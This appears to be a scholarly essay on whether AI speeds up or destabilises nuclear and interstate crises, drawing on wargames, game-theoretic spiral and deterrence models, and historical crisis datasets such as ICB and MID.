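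These plans fit Horowitz's hypothesis in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states take more risks with automation when they doubt their second-strike capability. The fit is loose because Schneider and colleagues do not report how many teams in each group delegated or automated. The list of sixteen actions included neither option, so the only record is what teams chose to write in their plans. Counting how often vulnerable and other teams mentioned delegation or automation would be an easy first test of the hypothesis.

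Players also risked nothing by automating, because the game ended once they had written their plan and no false alarm could set off an automated system. Teams might have been more cautious if the organisers had announced a one-in-ten chance of a mistaken launch and rolled a die to decide whether it happened.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Whether uncertainty leads to conflict may depend on what a government is uncertain about. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes three problems. Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities. Misperception is a failure to observe the rival's actions correctly, as when officers mistake a training launch for an attack. Misunderstanding is a government's uncertainty about what its rival has seen or how much its rival trusts it. For example, a government that doesn't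 realise its exercise looked like an invasion will misread the rival's response.

Their starting point is the spiral model, in which two states that both want peace end up in conflict because each fears the other is aggressive. In one version, the states take turns to move first, and each move is peaceful or hostile. An aggressive state is always hostile, while a normal state prefers to match what the other does. Suppose that a normal state scores 1 when both are peaceful, 0 when both are hostile, −1 when only the other is hostile and 0.5 when only it is hostile. Each state starts out 10 percent sure that the other is aggressive. A peaceful move looks hostile 5 percent of the time, and a hostile move always looks hostile. If both states are in fact normal, a single error can start a spiral:

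1. State A makes a peaceful move, which B sees as hostile. Out of 100 possible rivals, 10 would be aggressive and look hostile, and 4.5 of the 90 normal ones would look hostile by mistake. B's suspicion rises from 10 percent to 10 ÷ 14.5, or 69 percent.
2. B moves first in the next round. A peaceful move would earn it 1 if A answered peacefully and −1 if not, and a hostile move would earn 0 because A would answer in kind. B therefore needs at least an even chance of a peaceful answer. Allowing for the 5 percent chance that A misreads the move, B should be peaceful only if its suspicion is below about 47 percent. At 69 percent, it chooses hostility.
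3. A sees the hostile move but does not know that B misread the earlier one. A normal B would look hostile if either state had misread the other, which has a probability of 9.75 percent. A's suspicion rises to 10 ÷ (10 + 8.8), or 53 percent. This is also above the cutoff, so A becomes hostile too.
4. Both remain hostile. Neither learns anything from the other's behaviour, because a frightened normal state now acts exactly like an aggressive one.

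The trap depends on A not knowing about B's error. If A knew, it would see B's hostility as a reaction to a mistake, and its own suspicion would stay at 10 percent. A would make another peaceful move on its next turn, and B would have a 95 percent chance of reading that move correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal states always reach lasting peace eventually if both can see every misperception. They assume that states care only about the current round. A more patient state might risk a peaceful move even at 53 percent suspicion.

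Better sensors would reduce hostility less than they reduce errors. If peaceful moves looked hostile only 1 percent of the time, a single error would raise B's suspicion to 92 percent, because B would have more reason to believe what it saw. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study states that remember only the latest move and try peace again at intervals. With the numbers above, these states would try peace every third round if the error rate were 5 percent, and every twelfth if it were 1 percent. Errors would be five times rarer at the lower rate, but the share of rounds with any hostility would fall only from about 10 to 6 percent.

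The wargame varied only one of these three problems, mistrust, and only the part that concerns capabilities. Other State's aims were the same for every team, and its invasion was too obvious to misperceive. Misunderstanding could not develop because there was no live opponent and each scenario allowed only one move. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that a weakness makes leaders use nuclear weapons immediately, but it does not test the spiral model. The game also cannot isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the weakness made a team worse off as well as less certain.

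### From a cyber weakness to an opaque AI

A hackable command network is a reasonable stand-in for an AI system that an enemy has tampered with. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists data poisoning among the failures that could spread from civilian to military AI. In data poisoning, an adversary corrupts the examples a system learns from. Like the exploit in the game, this could give an attacker a hidden advantage of uncertain strength and duration. The players' eagerness to use the exploit may therefore carry over to attacks on a rival's AI.

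The vulnerable teams' restraint about their own weakness is less likely to carry over to AI. The exploit could only disable weapons, which gives a team less reason to order a launch. A faulty warning program could report an attack that is not happening and push its users towards launching. The vulnerable teams also knew they had a weakness and what it would do, whereas users of an opaque AI may not know whether it has one. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that such a system remains at least partly unpredictable to its users, even when no enemy has tampered with it.

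Attacking a rival's AI may also carry a danger that the wargame left out. In the CSIS games, some players worried that cutting a rival's communications would make its algorithms give worse advice because their information would be outdated. The exploit in the wargame only prevented a launch, so players did not have to consider what a damaged system might do.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) offers more direct evidence about how opacity affects users, though it concerns air strikes rather than nuclear crises. Researchers built a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets. They tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract posted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed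 information removed this gap, according to Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. The researchers found no automation bias.

This suggests that people can distrust a machine because they can't see how it reaches its conclusions, whereas pessimists usually fear that people will trust it too much. But the study itself cites reports that Israeli operators in the Gaza war approved an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds, as a commenter on Schneier's post pointed out. It is also unclear whether the extra detail helped by explaining the AI or simply by adding evidence about the target.

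### A direct test

An experiment on AI opacity could keep the crisis from the wargame and replace the cyber handouts with a warning system. The organisers would randomly vary three things:

- **The source.** Half of the teams get their warnings from an AI and half get identical warnings from human analysts. Without the human group, it would be impossible to tell distrust of machines from distrust of any adviser.
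- **The explanation.** Half see only the conclusion, such as "launch likely". The others also see the sensor readings and the reasoning behind it.
- **The rival's AI.** Half learn that it can find 60 percent of their mobile missile launchers. The others learn that the figure is somewhere between 30 and 90 percent, with 60 as the best estimate. Both groups then face the same threat on average and differ only in how certain they are, which the cyber handouts did not achieve.

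Each team would receive one false warning and one true one, in random order. If teams that saw only the conclusion followed the false warning more often, opacity would be causing automation bias. If they ignored the true warning more often, opacity would be causing distrust like that found in Israel. The pre-emption theory predicts that teams uncertain about the rival's AI will act earlier and more harshly, while the caution theory predicts that they will act later and more mildly. The response form should include boxes for delegating and automating the launch decision.

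After each move, players would also estimate how likely the rival was to want war, what it had just done and what it believed they had done. These answers would measure mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding separately. However, the organisers would need live opponents to see a spiral. They could tell teams in some pairs when the other side had misread a move, and not tell teams in other pairs. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts that conflict will last longer in the pairs that are not told.

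The choice of players also matters, since civilians may not respond to AI advice as soldiers do. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on a target identification task. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are more like the people who would advise a president. The officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, left humans some control and was subject to international oversight. The briefing should therefore specify the AI's purpose, the degree of human control and any international oversight, or players will make their own assumptions.

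With a scripted rival, about 128 teams would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate effect (half a standard deviation) for each of the three factors. At five players a team, that is 640 people, slightly more than took part in the cyber game. Live opponents would double the number, because the two teams in a match influence each other and count as one observation. Nuclear use would be a poor main outcome at this size, since distinguishing a rate of 11 percent from one of 21 percent takes about 210 teams in each group. The severity of a team's moves and its response time would be more informative because they vary in every game.

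## Speed in the historical record of wars and crises

No team in the cyber wargame cited fear that its own nuclear weapons were vulnerable as a reason to launch them. Real wars provide a much longer record of how governments act when they expect an attack. If having little time to decide is dangerous in itself, many wars should have begun because one side rushed to strike first.

### Wars that began from fear of an attack

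In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. He counted a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Only three qualified: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Reiter attributed this to the political damage a state suffers if it attacks first. On the morning of 6 October 1973, for example, Israeli leaders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Prime Minister Golda Meir still ruled out an air strike, because Israel would need American help and might not get it if it looked like the aggressor.

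In a preventive war, the attacker expects to be weaker in a few years and prefers to fight now. The Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, repeats Reiter's count but considers preventive wars common, judging by the reasons attackers give. Pre-emption matters more for the claim about speed because its timescale is days or hours.

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, found a much higher share, classifying about 29 percent of 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997 as pre-emptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 percent depending on the coding rules. He counted a war in this group if a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. The data did not include how imminent the threat was, so he could not separate the two motives, and his figure is therefore compatible with Reiter's. The share rose from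 15–18 percent in the nineteenth century to 30–39 percent after 1945. Weapons and communications became much faster over that time, but preventive wars could account for the whole increase.

Reiter counts China's intervention in Korea as pre-emptive, but *Putin's Preventive War*, an article on Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, classes it as preventive, because Beijing wanted to keep the United States from unifying Korea and stationing troops on the Chinese border. That would leave two pre-emptive wars out of 67.

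Fear of attack can still be dangerous even though Reiter attributes only three of 67 wars to it. The risk depends on how often leaders feared an imminent attack, including the times they did not start a war. If they had this fear on six occasions, three wars would mean a 50 percent risk each time, but if they had it on 300 occasions, the risk would be 1 percent. Even a rare cause of war can do enormous damage, and one of the three wars was the First World War.

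Haste can also contribute to wars that are not pre-emptive. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, explains this using the bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each side between 40 and 60. Now suppose that striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent. Each can then expect 45 from attacking, and the range shrinks to between 45 and 55. A purely pre-emptive war requires the range to disappear, which happens only when the advantage of striking first exceeds 10 points. A smaller advantage still narrows the range, making it more likely that the two sides will miss a deal if they misjudge each other. If AI helps an attacker find and hit targets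 before they move, it could narrow the range long before it eliminated it.

Scholars have looked for a related effect in the balance between attack and defence. Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. But Fearon (1997) judged the evidence "decidedly mixed" in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*. Neither view settles the question about speed, because weapons that favour the attacker give a state reason to hurry only if it gains something extra by moving first.

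### July 1914

The First World War is the standard example of leaders running out of time. After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June 1914, Austria-Hungary took 25 days to send Serbia an ultimatum, with 48 hours to reply. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, a week after the ultimatum. Germany confirmed the news the next morning and within hours demanded that Russia stop. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

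Mobilisation meant calling up reservists and sending them to the frontier by rail on a fixed schedule. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and planned to beat France before the slower Russian army was ready, so each day that Russia mobilised unopposed left Germany less time to do this. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July 1914 but cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor. His generals then warned that mobilising only against Austria would disrupt a full mobilisation later, and he approved general mobilisation again the next afternoon.

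On 1 August the German emperor believed for a few hours that Britain might keep France out of the war. He asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke refused, saying that nobody could improvise the movement of such an army. The general who had run the railway section later wrote a book to show that his staff could have redirected the army. The timetable may have been less rigid than Moltke believed, but his belief still limited the emperor's choices.

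The main rival explanation is that leaders wanted war, or at least accepted it, and that mobilisation timetables only set its date. Marc Trachtenberg has argued that Russian and German leaders in 1914 understood that general mobilisation meant war. German generals also feared that Russia's growing strength would make a later war harder to win. This preventive motive would have existed even if mobilisation had been slower.

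Historians could better tell the explanations apart if they knew whether another week would have produced a settlement. Britain was proposing talks, and the German emperor had suggested that Austria stop after taking Belgrade. But Germany had promised Austria its support in early July and had weeks to reconsider. The timetables clearly made late diplomacy harder, but the evidence that they caused the war by themselves is much weaker.

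### October 1962

The Cuban Missile Crisis is a better comparison, because the same people considered the same problem over several days while a tape recorder was running. President Kennedy learned of the missiles on the morning of 16 October. In the first meeting he said of the minimum response, "We're going to take out these missiles." Late on 18 October, he dictated a note for himself that his advisers' opinion had moved from an air strike to a blockade. He chose the blockade on 20 October and announced it two days later.

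The advisers used the time to find weaknesses in the first plan. Some said a surprise attack would look like Pearl Harbor. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, describes a similar aversion after 1945, giving moral objections to starting wars as probably the main reason Washington did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. The Air Force also could not promise to destroy every missile, as its tactical commander told Kennedy on 21 October.

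New photographs on 17 and 18 October showed sites for longer-range missiles, so the danger looked greater even as the preferred response became milder. A fall in the perceived threat therefore can't explain the change. In December, Kennedy said that a decision in the first 24 hours would probably have been less prudent.

But time did not calm everyone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had the same days to think and still urged an air strike on 19 October. Delay also increased the danger, because Soviet crews were getting more missiles ready to fire. Nobody taped the meetings of 17 and 20 October, so historians depend on notes for some of the discussions in which the advisers changed their minds.

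Faster analysis would have helped Kennedy only slightly in the Cuban missile crisis. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, analysts identified the missiles on the 15th, and Kennedy saw the evidence on the 16th. Software that analysed the photographs immediately might have saved two days. Kennedy then took four more days to choose a response. The gain from faster warning would have been lost if the same technology had made his advisers feel that they had to respond just as quickly.

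### What crisis datasets count

Estimating how often speed leads to violence requires more than two famous cases. The largest effort to collect comparable crises is the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) Project, which began in 1975. Its current dataset, *Version 16*, covers 512 crises from 1918 to 2021 and 1,131 cases of a state taking part in one.

Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, set out the rules. A case counts only if a state's highest leaders perceived the threat, the limited time and the danger of fighting that define a crisis. The coders rely on diaries, memoirs and speeches to establish when they did. For each state in a crisis, they record:

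- **The trigger.** There are nine types, from a verbal threat to a violent attack. One of them covers intelligence reports and new weapon systems.
- **The response time.** This is the number of days between the leaders' perception of the trigger and the state's main response, with the day of the trigger as day one.
- **The gravity of the threat.** The scale runs from economic harm to a threat to the state's existence.
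- **The violence.** Its four levels are none, minor clashes, serious clashes and full-scale war.

For the crisis as a whole, they also record whether anyone mediated.

These rules limit what the data can show about speed. Limited time is part of the definition of a crisis, so the dataset leaves out confrontations in which leaders felt no time pressure, and researchers can only compare hurried crises with slightly less hurried ones. Measuring response time in days also hides the differences that matter most for missile warning. A leader who responded in ten minutes and one who responded in ten hours would both score one. The dataset also excludes NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because they never reached the president as a threat.

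Recorded response time also starts when leaders notice the trigger, rather than when it happens. Suppose a rival moves missiles on a Monday, leaders learn of it on Wednesday and they respond on Friday. The response time is three days, counting both Wednesday and Friday. If software had alerted them on Monday and they had still responded on Friday, it would be five. Faster detection would therefore make the crisis look slower. Optimists hope AI will give leaders this kind of early warning, so an analyst who equated a long recorded response time with old technology would get their argument backwards.

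The Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) data are broader. They include any threat, display or use of force by one state against another since 1816, whether or not leaders thought they were in a crisis. Lindley counts about 2,300 such disputes. Conflicts that appear in both datasets are significantly more severe than those that appear in only one. One group of political scientists has published its own corrected version of the MID data and says that the managers of the original have admitted to thousands of errors.

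Both datasets compress a crisis into a single row. The MID entry for October 1962 lists a blockade, a show of force and a stalemate, but omits the change of plan from air strike to blockade. The International Crisis Behavior Events (ICBe) dataset is meant to recover the order of events within each crisis. Its coders went sentence by sentence through ICB's written summary of each crisis and recorded who thought, said or did what, to whom and in what order.

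| | ICB | MID | ICBe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a case | A crisis that leaders perceived | A threat, display or use of force | An event within an ICB crisis |
| Size | 512 crises, 1918–2021 | About 2,300 disputes by 2006, from 1816 | 18,783 events, 1918–2017 |
| Response time | Days from perceived trigger to main response | None | Order of events |
| Violence | Four levels | Level of force and deaths | Particular acts, such as a bombardment |
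| Mediation | Whether it occurred | None | Each mention of it |

Reading for meaning is hard even for people. When one expert coder attached a label to a sentence in ICBe, other coders agreed 65 percent of the time, while novices agreed with each other 31 percent of the time. Programs that search news reports for key words can do far worse. One widely used system recorded 263 nuclear detonations between 1995 and 2019, when there were about 20 tests and no attacks.

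### Which events come before the end of a crisis

Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, who built ICBe, used it in *What Is Escalation?* (2024) to study which actions escalate a crisis. They combined the human coding with labels from a large language model, keeping only details found by two experts or by one expert and the model. This gave them 65 percent more observations from 475 crises. They treated each sentence that described an event as one step and trained a statistical model to predict how many steps remained. An action counts as escalatory if it leads the statistical model to predict a longer crisis.

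Crises tended to end sooner after surrenders, retreats, large gains of territory and, to a lesser degree, battles. They tended to continue for more steps after ultimatums, new military alliances, declarations of war and broken-off negotiations, and for fewer after mediation and unconditional offers. This pattern does not match the usual division of actions into hostile and friendly. Douglass and colleagues think that fighting may shorten a crisis by showing both sides who is likely to win, while a new alliance makes that harder to judge.

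Douglass and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that a tough response makes an opponent back down. States more often mirrored each other, escalating when the other side did. The simple spiral model did not predict what came next well either. The researchers stress that these are correlations. Mediators may arrive when a crisis is already winding down, and the summaries may describe mediation near the end regardless of when it took place.

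The measure also departs from the ordinary meaning of escalation. A quick invasion that conquers a neighbour would count as de-escalation because it ends the crisis early. More importantly, each step is a sentence, not a unit of time. A crisis that lasted six days and one that lasted six months can both have 13 steps, the median in the data. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about the order of events but almost none about their pace. Testing the claim about speed would require a date, and ideally an hour, for every step.

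### Why fast crises look more dangerous than they are

Until someone does that, ICB's response times are the best available measure. The simplest test would be a regression, a method that fits a line relating an outcome to a possible cause:

violence = a + b × speed + error

Here speed is 1 for a fast crisis and 0 for a slow one, violence is 1 if fighting broke out and 0 if not, and b is the rate of violence in fast crises minus the rate in slow ones. If b were 0.30, fast crises would have turned violent 30 percentage points more often than slow ones.

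A grave threat causes both haste and violence, so fast crises can lead to fighting more often even if speed has no effect. The next table illustrates this with 200 invented crises, 100 grave and 100 mild. Fighting breaks out in 70 percent of the grave crises and 20 percent of the mild ones, regardless of speed, but 80 of the grave crises are fast and only 20 of the mild ones are.

| | Fast crises | Slow crises | Difference |
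|---|---|---|---|
| Grave threat | 56 of 80 violent (70%) | 14 of 20 violent (70%) | 0 |
| Mild threat | 4 of 20 violent (20%) | 16 of 80 violent (20%) | 0 |
| All | 60 of 100 violent (60%) | 30 of 100 violent (30%) | 30 points |

The regression estimate would be that speed adds 30 percentage points to the risk of violence, when the true effect is zero. The error equals the effect of gravity on violence (0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50) times the difference between fast and slow crises in the share that are grave (0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60), or 0.30.

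Since ICB records the gravity of the threat, an analyst can limit the comparison to crises of similar gravity. This solves the problem if the coding is accurate. But suppose coders put one crisis in five into the wrong category at random. Among the crises coded as grave, 67 percent of the fast ones and 45 percent of the slow ones would be violent. The gap would be the same among those coded as mild, so 22 of the original 30 points would remain after the correction. The errors may also not be random, because coders know how each crisis ended, and a threat can look graver in hindsight if it led to a war.

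A fair test of whether quick responses lead to violence should also leave out the violence that set off the crisis. If a crisis begins with a border attack, that attack cannot be a result of the victim's quick reaction. ICB has a separate field that distinguishes violence that set off a crisis from violence that came later. Comparisons of mediation have a similar problem. A mediator has less chance to enter a crisis that lasts a week than one that lasts a year, however quickly the leaders responded, so a study should compare mediation over the same number of days from the start of each crisis.

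Leaders may also avoid disputes that they expect to move dangerously fast, and those disputes would be missing from the data. Sample size is less of a problem. If half of the 512 crises were fast and about half of all crises were violent, a standard test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 12 percentage points in the rate of violence between fast and slow crises.

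### Changes in speed that leaders did not choose

A better test would use changes in speed that had nothing to do with the gravity of any particular dispute. The telegraph is an obvious candidate. Before it, a message took well over a week to cross the Atlantic. In June 1812 Britain announced it would suspend trade restrictions that were a main American grievance. The United States declared war two days later, before the news could arrive, and might not have done so if the message had travelled faster.

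Half a century later, slow mail may have helped keep the peace. In November 1861 an American warship stopped the British steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys. The news took 19 days to reach London, and Washington did not agree to free the men until late December. Both governments had weeks to calm down. The two cases suggest that fast communication can help when one side is making a concession and do harm when one side is angry. If so, measuring only the average effect of speed would hide these opposite effects.

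The date of the Atlantic telegraph connection was partly independent of diplomacy because it also depended on engineering accidents. The cable of 1858 failed within weeks, another snapped in mid-ocean in 1865, and a lasting one began work in 1866. But the American Civil War ended in 1865, so relations between London and Washington would have changed anyway. Researchers would need to study many pairs of capitals that were connected in different years, and compare the change in each pair's disputes after connection with the change over the same period among pairs not yet connected. The MID data go back far enough to cover these disputes, but researchers would have to collect response times from diplomatic archives. The telegraph also sped up newspapers and military orders, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of faster diplomacy, news and orders.

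The hotline between Washington and Moscow is closer in time to AI but harder to use as a test. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, which opened that August. Later superpower crises were less dangerous, but the Cuban crisis had also led to a treaty limiting nuclear tests and a general wish to avoid a repeat. After such an extreme crisis, the next few would probably have been milder anyway. There were also too few for a statistical comparison.

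The hotline made messages faster without requiring anyone to decide faster, so even a clear result would support only the optimists' point that technology can give leaders more time. A missile with a shorter flight time gives them less. AI could do either, depending on whether it speeds up the warning or the reply.

Cloud cover might provide a cleaner comparison, because it affects how early a government discovers a rival's move but has no connection with how threatening that move is. Clouds over Cuba, for example, delayed by several days the flight that found the missiles. Researchers could compare crises that began under clear skies with those that began under cloudy ones, provided that they knew when the rival had moved. Radar satellites, which can take images through clouds, have weakened this effect, so the comparison would work best for crises from about 1960 to 1990. Researchers can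 impose deadlines at random only in experiments and simulations.

### Coding AI in crises

None of the three datasets can show how AI has affected crises since 2022. ICB ends in 2021, ICBe ends in 2017, and the published MID data end even earlier. None of them has a field for AI or autonomy, although the complete ICB files contain more than 200 variables, according to the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Welcome to the ICB Data Viewer*. ICB's closest match is a code for the introduction of new weapons during a war, which its codebook illustrates with the German bombing of Britain in 1940. Only one of the 20 chapters in *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (2026), the project's new survey of the field, has language models in its title, and it uses them to code events. General databases of AI incidents would not fill the gap, because they have no comparison group of crises in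 which nobody used AI.

A dataset that could test the four claims would need to add at least the following fields to ICB's.

| Field | What coders would record | Claim it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Four times | When the event happened, when anyone detected it, when leaders learned of it, when they responded | Speed |
| Task | Whether AI detected, analysed, recommended, chose targets or released a weapon | Delegation |
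| Human control | Who could approve or stop the action, and how long they had | Delegation, reversibility |
| Knowledge | What the rival knew about the AI, and whether its users could see the reasons for its output | Opacity |
| Error | Whether the AI was wrong, who noticed and when | Opacity, speed |
| Recall and repair | Whether anyone stopped the action, and what was lost | Reversibility |
| Availability | Whether the state had such a system and did not use it | All |
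| Evidence | Official record, named witness, leak or guess | All |

Coders could apply this scheme to the near-boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026. They would enter "analysed" under task, because a chatbot had identified the cargo, and "wrong" under error, noting that officials noticed after the aircraft had taken off. They would enter "yes" under recall and "nothing lost" under repair, and list the evidence as a leak from four anonymous sources. The incident would not qualify as an ICB crisis, since no account shows that Chinese leaders saw a threat. It might fit better among what ICB calls one-sided crises, in which one state thinks it is in a crisis and its adversary does not. Earlier researchers found 109 of these between 1918 and 1994. False alarms from an AI system would tend to produce the same pattern, so the new dataset should keep cases in which only one state sees a crisis.

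Coders should also record "unknown" separately from "no", because journalists and investigators look harder at crises that end badly. Suppose that AI played a part in 100 of 200 crises, and that 30 percent of the crises with AI and 30 percent of those without it turned violent. If AI's role came to light in 80 percent of the violent cases and 20 percent of the peaceful ones, the dataset would list 38 crises with AI, of which 24, or 63 percent, were violent. If coders entered "no" for all the others, only 22 percent of the crises supposedly without AI would be violent. AI would look almost three times as dangerous only because its role stayed hidden more often in peaceful crises. Marking the unclear cases as "unknown" would at least show how much information was missing, and a team could then choose some peaceful crises at random and investigate them as thoroughly as the violent ones.

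Even with good coding, researchers would have few cases to study. ICB has recorded about five crises a year over the past century, which implies around 25 since the start of 2022. If AI played a part in half of them, a study could reliably detect its effect only if AI changed the rate of violence by more than 50 percentage points. Detecting a 12-point effect would take about a hundred years of crises. Near misses, aircraft interceptions and false warnings are far more common, and armed forces already record the timing of many of them to the second.

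## Fitting a crisis game to historical data

A state's decision to start a crisis depends on how it expects its rival to respond, and that expectation also affects how the crisis ends. Crisis datasets mostly leave out the challenges that states decided against, so a game-theoretic model that covers both the decision to start a crisis and the rival's response can reverse the conclusion a researcher would draw from the data alone.

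Suppose that 100 states each have a dispute with a strong defender, and another 100 each have one with a weak defender.

| | Strong defender | Weak defender |
|---|---|---|
| Potential challengers | 100 | 100 |
| Crises | 10 | 60 |
| Wars | 8 | 12 |
| Wars per crisis | 80% | 20% |
| Wars per pair of states | 8% | 12% |

Strong defenders deterred 90 of their 100 potential challengers, and so had fewer wars per pair of states. Most of the 10 challengers that went ahead were prepared to fight, so crises with strong defenders led to war four times as often as the others. A researcher who saw only the 70 crises might therefore wrongly conclude that strength provokes war.

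Counting pairs is a fair comparison only if the pairs are alike. If 60 of the 100 states facing strong defenders had no quarrel with them, the eight wars would have come from 40 real disputes, a rate of 20 percent, and a strong defender would again seem to make war more likely.

### Why credible threats fail in crises

This problem lay behind a long dispute about how often deterrence works. The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied crises in which a defender threatened to fight on behalf of a third state, and counted 34 successes in 58 cases. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed 51 of those cases, along with some from an earlier list. They accepted only ten as real tests of deterrence and found at most two successes.

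Huth and Russett defined successful deterrence the same way Lebow and Stein did, as a challenger holding back because the defender's threat persuaded it to, but the two teams disagreed about evidence. Huth and Russett looked for visible behaviour, such as troop movements and public threats, while Lebow and Stein wanted historical evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack and the defender to resist. Lebow and Stein blamed deterrence failures on psychology, arguing that leaders with strong motives to challenge ignore warnings or react violently to them.

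Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, offers an explanation that doesn't require leaders to be irrational. It separates general deterrence, which prevents a challenge in the first place, from immediate deterrence, which tries to stop a challenger that has already made a threat. The argument has four steps:

1. A leader who makes a threat and then retreats pays an audience cost at home. A state that cares little about the issue will therefore challenge only if it expects the defender to give way.
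2. If the defender looks likely to fight, only strongly motivated states challenge it.
3. The defender knows this and has little reason to bluff, so its counter-threat is believable.
4. The challenger already expected resistance, so the counter-threat rarely stops it.

When the defender looks weak, many challengers are opportunists, and even a doubtful counter-threat may make them back down. In any one crisis, a more credible threat is still more likely to work. The opposite pattern, in which less credible threats succeed more often, appears only when researchers compare crises that attracted different challengers.

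Lebow and Stein insisted on serious intentions, so they kept the cases in which Fearon would expect deterrence to fail. Their result is unlikely to be due to chance, since ten cases drawn at random from Huth and Russett's 58 would include two or fewer successes less than 1% of the time. But Lebow and Stein may also have judged outcomes more strictly than Huth and Russett did, and their result fits the psychological explanation too.

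Fearon's comparison of two German challenges helps separate the explanations. In 1903 Germany used warships to make Venezuela pay its debts, expecting no American resistance. President Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean and Germany accepted arbitration, although historians doubt that Roosevelt would have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought there was at least an even chance that Russia would fight for Serbia. Russian mobilisation convinced German leaders that the threat was real but did not stop Germany. A British warning on 29 July was less convincing, because German leaders still doubted that Britain would fight, but it led Bethmann to urge Austria to show restraint.

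These cases fit the selection argument well, though Fearon chose them to illustrate it. The figure for Russia also comes from one private conversation, which Bethmann's assistant recorded.

A more systematic prediction is that anything that makes a defender look committed before a crisis, such as an alliance, should be associated with deterrence failure once a crisis has begun. Huth and Russett found this pattern for alliances in 1984 and briefly suggested selection as the reason. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) developed this explanation using their data. By the same logic, a visible system of automatic retaliation could look useless in a crisis dataset even if it prevented most challenges.

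Part of the dispute was about what counts as success. Suppose a defender threatens war and then makes its ally give up some territory, and the challenger accepts. The threat may have prevented an attack or a larger concession, but the challenger still gained something by force. Fearon argues that the older theory can't classify such a case, because it distinguishes cases only by whether the challenger attacks. Danilovic (2001) added compromise as a middle category in a new list of cases from 1895 to 1985.

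### Estimating payoffs from moves

The political scientist Curtis Signorino proposed using the game itself as the statistical model. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, applied this method to Huth and Russett's data. In their game, an attacker decides whether to attack the defender's ally. If it does, the defender either fights or yields. Each payoff has a part that everyone can observe and a random part that only the state itself knows. If the random parts have a standard deviation of 1, the probabilities are:

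D = Φ((defender's payoff from war − its payoff from yielding) ÷ √2)

A = Φ((D × W + (1 − D) × Y − S) ÷ √(D² + (1 − D)² + 1))

D is the chance that the defender fights, and A is the chance of an attack. W, Y and S are the attacker's observable payoffs from war, from the defender yielding and from the status quo. The function Φ converts a score into a probability, so 0 becomes 50 percent and 1 becomes 84 percent. The second formula uses D as the attacker's forecast of whether the defender will fight.

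The next table shows the results if the attacker gains 2 when the defender yields, loses 2 in a war and scores 0 if it does nothing.

| Defender's payoff from war minus payoff from yielding | Chance that it fights if attacked | Chance of an attack | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2% | 92% | 2% |
| −1 | 24% | 79% | 19% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 76% | 21% | 16% |
| 3 | 98% | 8% | 8% |

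War is most likely in the middle row because attackers often move against weak defenders, who usually yield, and rarely move against strong ones, who would fight. A standard regression assumes that the chance of war only rises or only falls as the defender becomes more willing to fight, so it would miss this pattern.

Researchers estimate payoffs by running the calculation backwards from the recorded moves. If defenders in similar positions fought after 76 of 100 attacks, war must have been worth about 1 more to them than yielding. Each payoff is modeled as a weighted sum of things researchers can measure, such as the balance of forces or trade with the ally, and a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded moves most likely. This is called structural estimation because the estimates depend on the structure of the game.

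Signorino and Tarar found that nuclear weapons, arms transfers and trade all affected whether deterrence succeeded, contrary to Huth's earlier analysis. Democratic defenders were more likely to fight for their allies. Their model correctly classified over 96 percent of attackers' choices and 93 percent of outcomes. Always predicting that deterrence would succeed would have been right in only 59 percent of Huth and Russett's cases.

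These percentages overstate how well the model would predict a new crisis, because Signorino and Tarar scored it on the same cases they used to fit it. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) is much more pessimistic, arguing that researchers may learn to anticipate crises but will do little better than chance at predicting which become wars. If an outsider could see who would hold out longest, the rivals could probably see it too and would settle.

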